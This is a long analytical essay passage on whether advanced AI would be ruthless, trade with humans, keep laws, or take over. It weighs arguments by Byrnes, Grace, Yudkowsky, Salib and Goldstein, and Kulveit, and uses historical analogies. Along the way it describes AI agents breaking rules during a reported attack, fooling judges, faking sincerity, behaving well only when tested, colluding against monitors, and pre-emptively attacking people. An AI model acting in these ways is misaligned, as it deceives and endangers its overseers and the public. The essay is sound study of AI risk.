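In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Byrnes expects artificial superintelligence (ASI) to find its actions by search. Random actions would never found a company or invent a new science, so an AI that could do such things must have some way of finding the right actions. He thinks only two explanations work in practice. One is imitation, in which the AI does what a skilled person would do. The other is consequentialism, in which it wants certain results and searches for actions that bring them about.

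Language models are fairly decent because they imitate people, most of whom are fairly decent. Byrnes doubts that imitation can also make them superintelligent. To explain why, he imagines sealing millions of them in a box for thousands of years. Humans in a comparable position went from the Stone Age to modern science without outside help. To do the same, the models would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep, and he argues that errors would pile up unless they tested whether the ideas worked. Over the centuries, this testing would shape the models more, and the original human text would shape them less.

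Byrnes expects such a system to be ruthless by default because it searches for results by any means available. If told to make someone happy, it would maximise the chance that the person is happy, perhaps by drugging them. It would treat a rule against lying as a rule against getting caught. He says that people who built reinforcement-learning agents before language models became dominant saw such behaviour constantly.

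Humans are an obvious counterexample, since they pursue results well enough to have built a civilisation and most of them aren't ruthless. Byrnes agrees, and says most people aren't ruthless because evolution gave us social instincts. He thinks programmers could probably give an AI something equivalent, and he is working on this, but he says nobody yet knows how. His claim is therefore less sweeping than his title, because it is about what happens if the problem stays unsolved.

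One commenter proposed that developers keep training an AI's character for as long as it learns, and thought the AI would more likely than not stay decent. Byrnes replied that character training works because, in human writing, people who say they will be honest usually are. As the AI moves further from that writing, the link between what it says and what it does weakens. A fixed judge could rate the AI's behaviour instead, but a powerful learner would find ways to fool the judge.

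Another commenter thought that sincerity would work better than pretence. Someone who only pretended to care about his friends would have to keep track of both the truth and the pretence, and people are good at spotting fakes. Developers can observe an AI far more closely than friends can observe one another. Byrnes answered that a ruthless agent can copy whatever a sincere one does when copying is to its advantage. He also thinks that people find pretence draining because of their emotions, not because it is difficult. Neither has evidence about systems much more capable than today's, and the commenter's argument depends on inspection methods improving as fast as the AI does.

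Byrnes says he would definitely be confused if reinforcement learning from a random start, with no human text, produced an AI that was capable and kind. He would probably be confused if a model's reasoning became unreadable in any language and the model still behaved well. Developers have not yet run either test on a system that capable. The Hugging Face attack partly supports his side, since agents broke rules they understood in pursuit of a result. But they refused to deceive people directly even when deception might have helped, and a thoroughly ruthless planner would not have refused.

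### Whether good planning leads to power

Some readers of Amodei's essay think a model's psychology is irrelevant to whether it will seek power. Money, computing power and freedom from interference help with almost any goal, so an agent that plans well enough will find that many of its best plans involve gaining power, whatever its character. These critics say present models seldom seek power because they are not yet capable enough. They add that if one developer built a strong AI that didn't seek power, another could build a stronger one that did.

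Amodei's defenders reply that noticing an advantage is different from wanting it. An AI that writes software might recognise that ruling the world would improve its chances of finishing a program, and still spend its time thinking about the program, because training has shaped it to think about code. Much human skill seems to work this way. Experts often see the right move at once, while novices try to calculate the consequences and get them wrong. If language models act mainly from such habits, they will not seek power unless something in their training teaches them to.

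Grace had made a related economic argument. A system could make plans for Walmart and look after its profits without considering how to manipulate everyone's brains, because people who run shops don't behave that way. Employers already tend to prefer staff who follow the rules over staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. If relentless maximisers are as hard to control as people fear, buyers have a reason to want less relentless systems.

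The critics reply that the relevant case is fierce competition with few limits, where the most effective planners win. This is a good reply to anyone who expects tame systems to remain the only kind, but it concerns what people will choose to build rather than what AI minds are naturally like. The defenders of shaped habits have the stronger case about the nature of current models, whose behaviour varies far too much with training to follow from planning ability alone. That variation also means that a developer who rewards long, unsupervised pursuit of results may produce the habits the critics fear. One of the defenders said he would not want to risk building a human-level AI based on the argument.

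### How far human-likeness would reassure

Even minds that resembled people in behaviour, workings and motives could treat humans cruelly, since people can love their friends and be merciless to their enemies. One commenter on Byrnes's post cited Caesar, whose conquest of Gaul killed enormous numbers of people, the administrators of the Belgian Congo, and factory farming, which depends on millions of people who would never kick a dog. Byrnes accepts that an AI could be callous and cruel to humans without being a ruthless sociopath.

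Copying makes this variation more dangerous. Suppose one person in a hundred would do great harm if given the chance. A country of 50 million different people would contain 500,000 of them, with 49.5 million others to resist. If a developer instead picked one human-like character at random and ran 50 million copies, there would be a 99 per cent chance that none of the copies was dangerous and a 1 per cent chance that all of them were. But the developer could study the character before copying it, as Shulman noted of emulations.

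An AI would be easier to study if it were human-like. Marks and colleagues expect the dangerous traits of such an AI to be familiar ones, such as ambition, paranoia and resentment, which investigators know how to recognise. The AI could also have human-like reasons for resentment, such as a belief that people had forced it to work.

Many people with bad intentions do little harm because they would gain little from it. Grace gives this as a reason an AI's values need not be perfect, but she thinks incentives would probably restrain fewer kinds of mind as their abilities grew. Even the most powerful rulers in history have had to worry about losing power, and all of them have expected to die, so there is no record of how an ordinary person behaves without either fear.

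## Whether a society of AIs would trade with people and keep their laws

Countries that distrust each other often stay at peace because each wants to buy what the other sells. If AIs had the same reason to live in peace with people, it would matter less whether the AIs were kind. Pessimists doubt that AIs would trade with people, since humans don't trade with ants.

### Why nobody hires ants

In *We Don't Trade With Ants*, Grace (2023) takes this answer literally and asks why people don't trade with ants. Ants could do plenty of useful work, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, chasing other insects off crops, looking for smoke inside walls, or digging a tunnel for a pipe so that nobody had to dig up the garden. They could also leave the kitchen, so that people wouldn't have to kill them.

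Ants would work for low wages. A million ants eat about 2 kg of food a day, which would cost about $3 if they accepted sugar. Grace guesses that $5 would tempt them away from foraging. A colony of meat ants can strip about 70 grams a day from a small carcass, which is probably more than the crumbs on a small cafeteria's floor weigh. So the colony could clean that floor for $5 a day, while a human cleaner costs about $35 an hour.

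Grace concludes that people don't trade with ants mainly because the two can't communicate. People can't tell ants what they want done or promise them anything in return, and an ant may not have the memory to keep a promise for five minutes. AI systems can already talk to people, so this obstacle would not exist. The two sides wouldn't need to share every concept, because even an offer like "go over there and we won't kill you" would benefit both. But Grace admits that ants can do things humans can't, whereas people may eventually have no skills that an AI lacks.

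Readers of her essay objected that people can communicate with many animals but hardly ever trade with them. A trained dog understands commands and rewards, but its owner keeps whatever the dog earns. Beekeepers take the honey and leave the hive cheap syrup. If an animal doesn't suit its owners, they breed one that does. The most troubling comparison is slavery, because slave owners could talk to the people they enslaved and took their labour by force anyway. Communication makes trade possible, but a stronger party has a selfish reason to trade only if using force or replacing the weaker party would leave it worse off.

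Even a fair bargain might leave people badly off. A builder who wanted a plot of land might pay the ants living there to move, if they could ask, but he would pay no more than it would cost to exterminate them, which could easily be less than the nest is worth to the ants.

### Trading with someone who is better at everything

Economists have a more general reason to expect trade, known as comparative advantage. A party has a comparative advantage in making something if it gives up less of other goods to make it than the other party would. Even a party that is worse at making everything has a comparative advantage in something, unless both parties face the same trade-offs.

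Suppose an AI can work for one hour a day on one chip, and in that hour can produce 100 research results or repair 20 machines. A person working a ten-hour day can produce 10 results or repair 20 machines. Per hour, the AI is a hundred times better at research and ten times better at repairs. But the AI gives up five results for each machine it repairs, while the person gives up only half a result.

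If the AI needs 20 repairs a day and does them itself, it has no time left for research. If it gives the person two results for each repair she does, it can spend its hour on research and keep 60 of its 100 results. The person gets the other 40, when she could have produced only 10 alone, so both are better off.

But the person has to eat. A human body uses about 100 watts, or 2.4 kilowatt-hours a day, which would run a one-kilowatt chip for 2.4 hours. (Growing her food also takes land, and far more energy than the food contains.) Suppose the AI has spare chips but too little power, and it takes her energy. It can then do the repairs itself in one hour and spend the 2.4 hours her energy provides on research, which yields 240 results.

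| | AI's repairs | AI's results | Person's results |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trade | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| Trade | 20 | 60 | 40 |
| AI is short of power and takes the person's energy | 20 | 240 | 0 |
| AI is short of chips and takes the person's energy | 20 | 0 | 0 |

In the last case the AI gains nothing, because it has no spare chip to run on the extra energy and has lost its repairer. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) emphasises this distinction. People need energy but not computer chips, so an AI short of chips has a reason to employ people and can pay them in things it has plenty of. The paper suggests that even an AI short of energy might build fusion reactors and then find that chips were its limit again. This is possible, but factories can turn energy and materials into more chips, so a shortage of chips would protect people only while it was hard to relieve.

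The AI also has to trust the person it employs. In the example, hiring her gains it 60 results a day. If there were a 1 per cent chance each day that she would sabotage the machines, and the damage would set the AI back by more than 6,000 results, it would do better without her.

Yudkowsky objects in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024) that a trading partner's work may be worth less than its upkeep. He accepts the theory of comparative advantage, and gives an example in which two countries both save labour by trading hot dogs for buns. But he points out that the arithmetic only holds if everyone's labour continues to exist. When cars arrived, horses could still pull carts, but the work of many was no longer worth the cost of their hay, and their owners sent them to the glue factory.

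Yudkowsky mainly argues against the hope that superintelligences would leave Earth alone because they had the whole solar system to use. Earth receives less than one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so a civilisation that collected the rest would lose almost nothing by leaving Earth its share. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, who has $170 billion, for $77. That is the same share of his fortune, but he still wouldn't hand it over without a reason. Offering him a biscuit in return for the $77 wouldn't work either, because he can buy biscuits for much less elsewhere.

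Some critics reply that Arnault does give money to charity, and that humanity would only be asking to keep something it already has. Christiano has argued that AIs might care about people very slightly, which could be enough if sparing them took so few resources. Yudkowsky answers that people would then survive mainly because the AIs cared, and the size of the solar system would matter very little. That seems right, so people can't avoid the problem of what AIs will want by pointing to how much room there is. An AI with a trace of human kindness might also have a trace of human cruelty. And sparing Earth is a tiny sacrifice only for a civilisation that has already spread across the solar system. For the first AIs to need a lot of land and power, nearly everything within reach would be on Earth.

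Yudkowsky also doubts that every AI would be content with a modest share, since companies keep replacing easygoing models with more ambitious ones that earn more. A varied population doesn't help much, because even if most AIs were content, a single ambitious one could take what the others left.

### Property and contracts for AIs

People could change the law to try to make trade more attractive than force. At present an AI system is its developer's property. A developer that dislikes the system's goals can retrain or delete it, and the state will help the developer if the system resists. An AI that understood this would have a reason to attack first. Salib, a legal scholar, and Goldstein, a philosopher, model the situation as a game in which each side can leave the other alone or attack it, meaning try to disempower it permanently.

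| | AIs attack | AIs leave people alone |
|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AIs 0 |
| **People leave AIs alone** | People 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each side does better by attacking whatever the other does. Both therefore attack and end up with 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000.

A treaty would not solve the problem, because if one side broke it, the other would have no court left to sue in. Promising AIs that nobody will switch them off would not be enough either. Keeping that promise would burden people without benefiting them, so the AIs would expect people to break it eventually.

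Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the rights that companies already have to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. An AI could then sell a vaccine design for computing time, and a court could enforce a deal of that size. In their model, each trade is worth 3 points to each side. A successful attack is worth 5,000 points but can happen only once, while trade can continue. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned more than it could have by attacking.

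The model assumes that a trade next year is worth as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that dropping this assumption would generally just require more trades, but it can also reverse the result. If each trade is worth a fraction d less than the one before, an endless series is worth 3 ÷ d, which is more than 5,000 only if d is below 0.06 per cent. With one trade a day, AIs would have to discount the future by less than about 20 per cent a year, and with one a month, by less than 0.7 per cent a year. The discount has to include the risk that people will stop being useful or will attack first. The payoffs are only illustrative, but the calculation shows that peace depends on how much trade there is and how long both sides expect it to last.

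Lasting trade also depends on the value of an attack staying the same. An AI that expects to be much stronger next year could trade this year and attack then. If people foresaw this, they would have a reason to attack first. Salib and Goldstein think trade largely avoids this problem, because a more capable AI has more valuable uses for its time and so gains more by leaving lesser jobs to people. That is true when chips are scarce, but it doesn't protect people if the AI would rather have the energy they use than their work.

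Even if the AIs preferred peace, they might offer poor terms. In one of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning. Each side could expect 40 per cent from fighting, so it would prefer any settlement that gave it more. If the AIs instead had a 95 per cent chance of winning and the war would destroy only 5 per cent, they could expect about 90 per cent from fighting, and would reject any settlement that left people more than about a tenth. People could improve their terms by making a war more destructive, for example by preparing to wreck whatever the AIs wanted to capture, but building the means to do so would be dangerous.

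The model has only two players, people and AIs. Salib and Goldstein think this may be realistic at first, because copies that share goals and can coordinate would act as a single player. In a society of AIs with different goals, those that profited from trade with people would have a reason to stop other AIs from launching an attack that would end that trade. But an AI that attacked successfully might keep most of the gains while the others shared the losses, so the AIs would need some way to police one another.

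*Consider granting AIs freedom* (Barnett, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion. Barnett expects some AIs with goals of their own to try to escape or to campaign for rights. He argues that they would have less reason to deceive people if the law let them pursue those goals openly. In *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* (2025), he adds a moral case and questions the common assumption that preventing human disempowerment should be the main goal. Someone who supports AI rights only to keep people safe can accept his argument about deception without accepting this later one.

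Many people object that property would make a dangerous AI more dangerous, since it could buy weapons, influence or more computing power. They would withhold property rights until developers had shown that an AI's values were sound. Salib and Goldstein reply that rights make no difference for the weakest and strongest AIs. People can control the weakest without granting them rights, and if the first candidates for rights are strong enough to win without losses, "We are dead either way." For AIs between these extremes, they expect rights to reduce the danger more often than they increase it. The law could take the rights away from any AI that used its wealth to become more dangerous, and an AI with property would at least have something to lose. Salib and Goldstein would also deny AIs the right to copy themselves freely, improve themselves or keep their activities private.

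These limits would be hard to enforce. An AI could hire someone else to do the forbidden research, and developers have commercial reasons to copy and improve AIs whatever rights the AIs have. The proposal may work best for a population of roughly human-level agents that courts can still follow. It could also serve as a sign of good faith. In Salib and Goldstein's final version of the game, mutual attack is still a stable outcome if each side expects it, and a law that visibly protected AIs would give them some reason to expect peace.

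There is some evidence that trade makes peace more likely. Salib and Goldstein cite a survey in which about twice as many studies linked trade to peace as found the opposite. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have had less religious violence. In an experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade were more likely to vote for parties that favoured peace. But Britain and Germany were major trading partners when they went to war in 1914. And in all these cases, both sides were human and needed similar things to live.

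### Whether AIs would protect human property to protect their own

Another reason AIs might respect people's property is that they want other AIs to respect theirs. According to *The case for AI property rights*, if a group of superhuman AIs robbed people, every AI would have to wonder who would be next. The essay compares people's position to Alaska's. Alaska has about $1 trillion of wealth, excluding federal property, and the other 49 states could easily change the constitution and take it. They don't, partly because no state's property would then be safe.

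Hanson's humans, who live on their investments after ems have taken their jobs, depend completely on this argument. Its weakness is that robbers can distinguish their victims from themselves. In the 1830s the Cherokee had a written constitution, a newspaper and a favourable ruling from the US Supreme Court, but the government still drove them off their land in 1838, and thousands died. White landowners did not conclude that their own farms would be next. Alaskans are Americans like everyone else, whereas AIs could easily distinguish themselves from humans.

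The argument is stronger if AIs differ greatly from one another. A model that expected a much better one to replace it next year would be in nearly the same position as people, and might want a firm rule against robbing those who have become obsolete. Such models could be useful allies for people, though they would be growing weaker too.

### A company that came to rule

People who compare AI to corporations usually have in mind companies that mostly obey the law. The English East India Company did not remain one. Elizabeth I chartered it in 1600 to trade with Asia, and trade was its main business for about 150 years. In 1686 it went to war with the Mughal Empire, which ruled most of India, and lost so badly that it had to ask the emperor's pardon and pay a fine before going back to trading.

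The empire began to break up after 1707. At Plassey in 1757, the Company's army of about 3,000 men defeated an army of about 50,000 led by the ruler of Bengal, largely because the Company had made a secret agreement with one of his commanders. Powerful local bankers supported the plot. Eight years later the Mughal emperor granted the Company the right to collect Bengal's taxes, which helped it pay for a larger army, made up mostly of Indian soldiers. The Company kept collecting taxes during a famine that began in 1769 and killed at least a million people in Bengal.

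The East India Company's staff were no cleverer than the people they came to rule. Trade helped the Company conquer India by giving it money, local knowledge and allies. The Company had earlier stayed peaceful mostly because the Mughal Empire was strong. This fits Salib and Goldstein's model, in which a party trades for as long as it would gain less by attacking.

Most companies never get the chance to do anything similar, because their government has far more force than they do. The East India Company also had a government above it, but London was months away by sea and many members of Parliament profited from Company shares. Parliament passed its first major law to supervise the Company's rule in 1773, 16 years after Plassey, when the Company had asked for a rescue loan. The Crown took over the Company's territories only in 1858, after a huge rebellion. In those first 16 years, an AI company's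 workers, thinking at ten times human speed, could do 160 years' worth of thinking, and the government might by then depend on the same AI to run its own departments.

The Hudson's Bay Company had a royal charter too, and a claim to an enormous part of North America, but it never conquered the people who lived there. For almost two centuries, it needed Indigenous trappers to supply it with furs. In 1869, without consulting the people who lived on the land, the company agreed to transfer its claim to Canada, which wanted the land for settlers. The trappers were as skilled as before, but Canada valued their land more than their work, and it moved many of the people living there onto small reserves.

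### When strong nations met weaker ones

Conquest is the bleakest comparison. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro and 168 men captured Atahualpa, the ruler of the Inca Empire. Atahualpa offered a room full of gold and two of silver for his freedom. His subjects delivered the treasure, and the Spaniards killed him the next year. The two sides could communicate and had made a bargain, but nobody could enforce it.

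Weaker nations did better when strong ones were divided. Siam stayed independent while Britain and France took over its neighbours, partly because each wanted a buffer between its colonies and the other's. In 1896 Ethiopia defeated an Italian invasion at Adwa with the help of modern rifles it had acquired from Europeans. People facing a society of AIs might play rivals off against one another, or get one AI to sell them the means to resist another. They could not do this with a single mind, or with many AIs that preferred one another to people.

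But rivalry among the people they conquered also helped conquerors. Cortés could not have taken the Aztec capital in 1521 without tens of thousands of allies from Tlaxcala and other cities that hated the Aztecs. Spain then ruled Tlaxcala too, though it let the city keep some privileges. A human government that used powerful AIs to defeat its enemies could likewise end up ruled by those AIs.

Conquerors have nearly always needed the conquered to farm, mine and pay taxes. This need rarely made them kind, but it usually gave them a reason to keep their subjects alive. A society of AIs that could do all this work itself would not have that reason.

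### Institutions that stop needing people

People could also lose their influence without a conquest or a hostile AI. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. People also have formal controls, such as votes, but these work better when the people using them are hard to replace.

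AI could remove this need one sensible step at a time. A firm that replaces its staff with AI can charge lower prices, and its rivals have to do the same. As wages shrink, the government comes to rely on taxes from AI companies and has more reason to please them than to educate or employ its citizens. Amodei warned that machine police and soldiers would also carry out orders that people might refuse. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government that relies on AI taxes to states that live on oil revenue, which often give less attention to their citizens. They think the changes would reinforce one another, since the companies that dominated the economy could also buy political influence and shape what people read and watch.

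This argument applies even without superintelligence, to a population of AIs that are roughly as capable as people, cheaper to employ and quite friendly. It also challenges Salib and Goldstein's proposal, which relies on human work staying valuable. Giving AIs property could even speed up the process, because they could then compete with people for land and political influence as well as jobs.

Critics answer that people with obedient AIs would act to prevent this. They could ask their AIs where current policies were leading, and use their help to organise, lobby and vote for better ones. On this view, if people understood what was happening and still lost control, something else must have gone wrong, such as the AIs not really obeying or a few owners controlling them all. This is a good reply to the idea that people would drift into helplessness without noticing, but competition can trap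 even people who understand it. Every firm might prefer that all firms employ humans, yet a firm that did so alone could go bankrupt.

Institutions may also serve people they don't need. Many countries spend heavily on pensioners, most of whom will never work again, and Norway has remained a healthy democracy despite its oil wealth. But pensioners can vote, and younger people expect to become pensioners themselves, whereas no AI expects to become human. Norway was already a democracy with strong courts and unions when it found oil in 1969. States that found oil before they had such institutions have seldom built them afterwards.

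## What comparisons of this kind can prove

Comparisons with ants, oil states and the East India Company each suggest a different future for people who live beside advanced AI, so anyone who wants a forecast has to decide which comparison to trust. In November 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about how to make that choice during a long exchange on their shared blog about whether an AI could improve itself fast enough to take over the world. MIRI published the exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

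### A hammer and a cup of hemlock

Hanson began with Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that people could use computers to build better tools, then use those to build even better ones. His team invented the mouse, and in 1968 it demonstrated video conferencing and the kind of linked text later used on the web. The team seemed as likely as any small group to race ahead of everyone else by improving its own tools. But the tools never made it radically more productive, and it broke up after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson thinks most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He asked why a small team of AI minds, or a single AI mind, should do better.

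Yudkowsky thought such comparisons relied on surface likeness. Hanson answered in a post called "Abstraction, Not Analogy" that whether a likeness is superficial depends on what one wants to know. Knowing that a hammer and a mask have similar colours doesn't help someone work out how hard the hammer is to carry, but it does help someone decorating a wall. To analyse the arrival of machine minds, Hanson wanted to use economists' concepts for explaining growth, which thousands of researchers had tested over decades. In those terms, he thought, the arrival of machine minds resembled that of humans, farming and industry.

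Hanson therefore thinks the mistake is to replace well-tested concepts with ones devised for a single case. In a comment on *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes*, an earlier post in the same argument, he said that anyone can dismiss a comparison with past events as superficial, but that forecasts based on the details of the new case are mostly no better.

Yudkowsky, in *Whence Your Abstractions?*, replied that there are two ways to predict that hemlock will kill Socrates. One is to notice that he is human and that other humans who drank it died. The other is to work out from his biochemistry that a chemical in hemlock will stop his nerves from controlling his muscles. The second method works even for someone who has never seen a person drink hemlock. Yudkowsky thought a self-improving AI would be as new as the first living thing, which nobody could have predicted from earlier events of the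 same kind, though its atoms behaved as atoms always had. He thought it was a mistake to group very different things because they look alike, then expect the newest to behave like the rest. In his view, using one word for human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI nearly settled the argument in advance.

One reader pointed out that Yudkowsky's favourite concept, the "optimization process", is just as broad, since it covers both natural selection and human thought. Another found the hemlock example unfair because it compares a five-year-old's reasoning with a graduate's.

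The two methods also resemble each other, since both rely on precedents. A chemist who has never seen anyone drink hemlock still relies on thousands of earlier experiments with similar molecules. Hanson wants precedents for the whole event, while Yudkowsky is satisfied with precedents for its parts. Both methods are hard to apply to advanced AI. Economists tested their concepts on economies in which people did nearly all the thinking, and advanced AI would change that. Nobody understands the parts of a self-improving AI as well as chemists understand molecules, because nobody knows how much each improvement would help the AI find the next one.

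Hanson and Yudkowsky could perhaps agree that a comparison is most useful when the cause of the outcome in the old case is also present in the new one. The Hudson's Bay Company's long peace with its trappers, for example, is a reason to expect peace with AIs only if AIs will need human workers. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, reports that people generally prefer comparisons whose similarities are causally connected over ones whose similarities are isolated. People may still disagree about which causes matter. *Analogy, Expertise, and Experience*, an article about legal reasoning, argues that the similarities a person notices depend on training and experience. That may be why Hanson, an economist, noticed growth and Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, noticed search.

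### Choosing the class that gives the answer

People who call corporations superintelligences may be committing what Arbital calls the noncentral fallacy, which is treating an atypical member of a class as if it were typical. Describing a surgeon to a patient only as someone who cuts people with knives is accurate but misleading. Similarly, a company may count as superintelligent because it designs airliners that no single person could. But companies depend on human staff who think at human speed, so the fact that humanity has survived them is weak evidence that it would survive an AI without those limits.

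Arbital's other main criticism is "reference class tennis". A reference class is the group of past cases that someone uses to forecast a new one. One side says that AI is a new technology, and people have always adapted to new technologies. The other replies that AI is a cleverer species, and cleverer species have driven others to extinction. They could agree on every fact about the past and still disagree about AI, because each has chosen the class that gives the answer they want.

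The same Arbital page criticises people who conclude that superintelligence must be harmless because something like it already exists. It also calls it derailing to say that corporations are the real danger without first showing that superintelligence is harmless or very unlikely.

These charges hold only if the differences matter to the question at hand, as Arbital acknowledges. For example, we can learn a lot from corporations about whether an organisation can pursue a goal that none of its members holds, and their slowness doesn't matter to that question.

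The same objections can be made to the comparison with insects. Ants are an extreme example of creatures weaker than people, since they can't talk or make a promise. Toddlers and pensioners are also weaker than the adults around them, and most live far better than ants. The choice of example therefore determines whether the conclusion is frightening or comforting.

In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, Vinding (2020) criticises a milder version of the comparison, in which AI will be to people what people are to chimpanzees. He argues that the most important differences between people and chimpanzees are steps from nothing to something, which can happen only once. For example, chimpanzees have no physics, but people's physics already predicts the movements of the planets very accurately, so a superintelligence could only make those predictions slightly better. He says the same of technology that each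 generation builds on. He also quotes Hanson's remark that goldfish don't understand people mainly because goldfish, unlike people, seem incapable of abstract thought, and the writer Ramez Naam's point that people can already calculate limits on a computer built around an entire star.

Vinding's argument is a good answer to anyone who thinks people could understand nothing about a superintelligence. But someone can know the limits on a system without knowing what it will do. A beginner who has learned every rule of chess still can't foresee how a grandmaster will beat him. The argument also doesn't rule out the further mental faculty Bostrom describes, which would add as much as language did.

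Vinding also disputes the idea that all humans are crowded together on a scale of intelligence, with the village idiot just below Einstein and AI far above both. In chess, his example, a beginner has a rating of about 300, and the highest rating any person has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882. Estimates put the best possible player at around 3,600. The gap between Carlsen and a beginner is therefore more than three times the gap between Carlsen and perfect play. However, even the smaller gap is enough to lose nearly every game. The formula behind the ratings implies that Carlsen would score less than 2 points in 100 games against the perfect player, counting a draw as half a point.

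Vinding then uses a reference class of his own, economic growth, and thinks that what people know about it makes a sudden takeover by one AI unlikely. In *When Machines Improve Machines* he quotes Naam's example of Intel, which uses its chips to design faster chips and yet has grown more slowly as it has got larger. Intel's designers were human throughout, though, so the example leaves out the part of the loop that AI would speed up. Vinding also argues that shortages of hardware and energy would soon hold back even a millionfold increase in the number of programmers. That argument is stronger than the Intel comparison, because those shortages would still matter if the programmers were machines.

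### Objections to both pictures

The computer scientist Boaz Barak argues in *Metaphors for AI, and why I don't like them*, a 2023 post on his blog Windows on Theory, that modern AI is fundamentally new and that no single metaphor captures it. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi had compared language models to markets, bureaucracies and democracies, which also turn enormous amounts of information into something usable, such as a price or a decision. Barak finds this interesting but points out that it doesn't cover most of what people do with ChatGPT, such as learning a subject or writing a program.

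He also doubts the single-mind model, which treats AI as a new species with a bigger brain, because it suggests that AI will be better than people at everything. He says that intelligence is many different skills, and that even the best mathematicians can't be ranked, since each can prove things that the others can't. He accepts that some AI will eventually be like an individual creature, but doubts that most will.

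Barak likes the paperclip maximiser as an illustration but thinks such a system is unlikely. He expects intelligent AIs to see the danger of pursuing one goal too far, just as people have learned to diversify their investments. This argument is also a comparison with people, and I don't find it convincing. An investor diversifies to be sure of having money later. An AI that wanted only paperclips might likewise use several methods of making them, but it would have no reason to want anything else.

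He advises saying only that a particular aspect of AI, or a particular kind of AI used in a particular way, is like something else. He applies this advice to a comparison he favours himself, between how people and AI models learn. The comparison suggests that models should benefit greatly from a curriculum, as schoolchildren do, but he had not yet seen a convincing demonstration of this.

Comparisons can also influence policy without proving anything. Matthijs Maas collected 55 of them for LawAI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*. International lawyers, for example, have compared autonomous weapons to ordinary weapons, combatants, child soldiers and animals used in war, and each comparison has different consequences for whether the weapons are legal. According to Maas, calling AI an alien draws officials' attention to deception and to how hard AI is to understand, while comparing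 it to a market or a bureaucracy draws attention to bias and to whether it serves the people it is supposed to act for.

The choice of metaphor may have a modest effect on which policies people prefer. Maas cites a 2011 study in which most people who read about crime as a "beast" recommended tougher law enforcement. A smaller majority of those who read about it as a "virus" also preferred law enforcement, but this group gave more weight to measures like those used in public health. Maas suggests asking what each metaphor hides and what policies would follow from another, rather than looking for the correct one. This would help a regulator notice more possible dangers, but not decide which are real.

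In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) would treat AI like electricity or the internet, which they call normal even though both transformed society. They reject treating it as something like a separate species, so a nation of machine minds fits their view no better than a single mind does.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is mainly about the time between an invention and its effects. Somebody has to turn a new ability into a product, people have to learn to use it, and organisations and laws have to change. Each step takes time and gives people a chance to intervene. Air traffic control, for instance, still uses technology from the middle of the twentieth century, despite the enormous cost of not replacing it. In a later guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they say that even an AI that improved itself could not remove these limits, because many of them lie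 outside the AI. They also think people can control AI without first aligning it, and that doing so doesn't seem particularly hard.

They describe their thesis as almost tautological, but events have tested one of its claims, that risks become real when somebody deploys AI, not when somebody develops it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in a developer's test, and most of them ran on an unreleased model. If that test counts as deployment, then so does a great deal of AI research, and slow adoption by customers would not prevent such an attack.

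*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims, including that AI will spread slowly and that control without alignment is enough. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply, argues that even if AI's effects arrive gradually, this would not show that AI is the same sort of thing as earlier technologies. Kittens and babies both grow gradually, for example, but only babies learn to talk. This is true, but it is a better objection to the word "normal" than to the argument about delays, which would also apply to many unusual technologies.

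Narayanan and Kapoor have also made predictions that could count against their view if they turn out to be wrong. They expect that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

### Cases where the advice differs

The population picture and the single-mind picture also lead to different predictions, some of which researchers could test on present systems. Suppose one instance of a model falsifies a company's accounts. A manager who thinks of instances as employees would stop that one and look for the cause. An engineer who thinks of them as parts of one mind would stop them all. They could test who was right by giving the same job to fresh instances that had read different documents. If nearly all of these falsified the accounts too, the fault would be in the weights. That result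 would still not show that the instances shared a goal.

The Hugging Face attack doesn't settle how well AIs would check or report on one another, because both models belonged to OpenAI and the agents had no obvious way to report anything. Researchers would learn more from repeating the test with a reporting channel if they also included models from competing companies.

Whether an AI will keep its agreements is the hardest thing to test in advance. It could keep one until it was strong enough to gain by breaking it, so both pictures could predict the same good behaviour for years. A capable AI might also recognise a test and behave well only while being tested. Bad results would therefore be more informative than good ones.

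| Case | Advice on the population picture | Advice on the single-mind picture | Expected if the population picture is right | Expected if the single-mind picture is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A flaw found in one instance | Stop that instance and check its instructions and context | Stop every instance and retrain the model | Fresh instances with different material rarely repeat the fault | Fresh instances repeat it whatever they have read |
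| A rival AI offered as a check | Use it, and reward it for the faults it finds | Do not rely on it | It reports faults that testers have planted, even when the other AI offers it a share of the gains | It joins in, or cannot follow the other AI's work well enough to find the faults |
| An AI that reports on another | Provide a safe channel and protect those that use it | Do not treat a lack of reports as evidence of safety | Some instances report and others do not, depending on what each knows and stands to gain | All stay silent, or all report only when it serves their common goal |
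| A negotiated agreement | Make separate contracts, and let AIs that profit from them help to enforce them | Rely on it only while people can punish a breach | Some AIs break their contracts while others keep theirs and help to punish the breach | All keep the agreement until breaking it pays, then break it together |
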